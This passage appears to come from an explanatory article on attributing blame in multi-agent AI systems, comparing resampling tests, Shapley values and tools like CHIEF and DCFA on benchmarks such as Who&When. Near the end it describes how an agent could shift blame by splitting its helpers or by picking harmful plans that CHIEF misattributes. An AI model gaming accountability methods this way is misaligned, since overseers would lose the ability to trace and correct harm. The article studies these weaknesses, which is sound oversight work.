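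The rule handles a standby well when the agent itself started it. Suppose the agent first decides whether to start a standby and then whether to delete the files itself, each with probability 1/2, and it does both. Redrawing the decision to delete changes nothing, because the standby deletes the files anyway. But redrawing the decision to start the standby also redraws the decision to delete, so the files survive a quarter of the time. The blame therefore falls on the agent's decision to start the standby. If the standby belongs to someone else and always runs, no decision by the agent has any effect, and the agent escapes blame, as it does under the but-for test.

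Rerunning a step with fresh randomness can also make it appear to have an effect it didn't have. In the flood example, a helper moves the files and a flood destroys them wherever they are. If we resample the decision to move them and simulate the night again, there is no flood half the time, so the decision appears to have an effect of 0.5 although it made no difference. Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's own effect would require the same random numbers in both versions of the run, and that this is hard to arrange once the agents' conversations diverge.

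### The Shapley test

Blaming one step also fails when two steps cause harm only together. Shah uses the Shapley value for these cases. To calculate it, the software keeps some steps as they were, resamples the rest and records how often the outcome is bad.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step system in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong. It assigned those two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third a share close to zero. The three shares add up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

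We can check these figures by hand. The true total of 0.91 equals 1 − q², where q is the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q is 0.3. If we redraw both steps, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.09. Holding one step at its bad value raises that probability to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Each step therefore adds 0.21 if we hold it first and 0.70 if we hold it second, an average of 0.455. The estimates are close to this average. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. Their total, 1.61, counts much of the harm twice.

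If an agent gives a bad instruction and its helper then makes a bad decision, the agent and helper share the blame about equally. This is better than blaming only the helper, though an agent can still shift Shapley shares by splitting its helpers.

The test shows that the method calculates correctly on a system built so that the answer is known. Shah reports no accuracy on Who&When or any other collection of real failures. The demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared results without doing anything, and real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope. An operator can't safely rerun a command a thousand times if it deletes files or emails a stranger. The language model is also hard to replay, because hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at their most predictable setting. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did repeat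 its output exactly.

### What it costs to find a cause

Rerunning a system takes a lot of computation. FAMAS has the best score on long logs in the table above, but according to Wang and colleagues' paper on CHIEF, it uses about 432,000 tokens per long log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. FAMAS's reruns also show only which actions tend to accompany failure, not that those actions cause it. DCFA uses about 32,000 tokens and five minutes per log, averaged over the whole benchmark.

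An exact Shapley calculation must cover every set of steps that might be held fixed. Three steps have 8 such sets, but 30 steps have more than a billion. Shah's software therefore samples the orders in which steps could be added and stops at a set limit. Lowering that limit makes its estimates less precise.

Actual causes are also hard to find, because we have to search for a contingency as well as a cause. Halpern showed in 2015 that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed contingency quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every model. Triantafyllou and colleagues kept the search manageable in their card-game experiment by considering at most four actions at a time. With 12 actions, there are 793 such combinations. The longest Who&When log has 130 steps, which give about 11.7 million combinations, and each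 might need many reruns to allow for chance.

An operator can reduce the search by testing only the steps where the agent started or instructed a helper. Five such steps give only 31 combinations to try. This approach needs a good delegation log, and it would miss harm the agent caused by other means, such as lying to an employee.

### From diagnosis to penalty

All these methods diagnose failures after they happen. None of the experiments described here used the diagnosis to penalize an agent that could plan around the penalty. The DCFA paper describes its method as an aid to human analysis and warns against using it as an automatic accountability mechanism.

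The benchmarks also address a different problem. Who&When counts only wrong answers to questions as failures, so it would leave out a team that answered correctly but deleted 1,000 files along the way. Because every log contains a failure and the method must attribute it to an agent, the scores don't measure how often a method would blame an agent after a harmless run, which matters to an operator who checks every run.

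Mistakes in individual cases matter less if they cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One made the most decisive errors across all its logs. An operator who adds up the blame assigned over hundreds of runs might get a fair total from a method that is often wrong about single runs.

CHIEF's errors cancel out only if the agent doesn't know, or doesn't care, how the method works. An agent that did know could choose plans for which CHIEF would attribute the harm to another agent, just as a planner can select plans that exploit errors in its world model. CHIEF names the wrong agent in about 22% of long logs, so if its errors were independent, ten harmful plans would have a 92% chance of including at least one that it attributes to the wrong agent.
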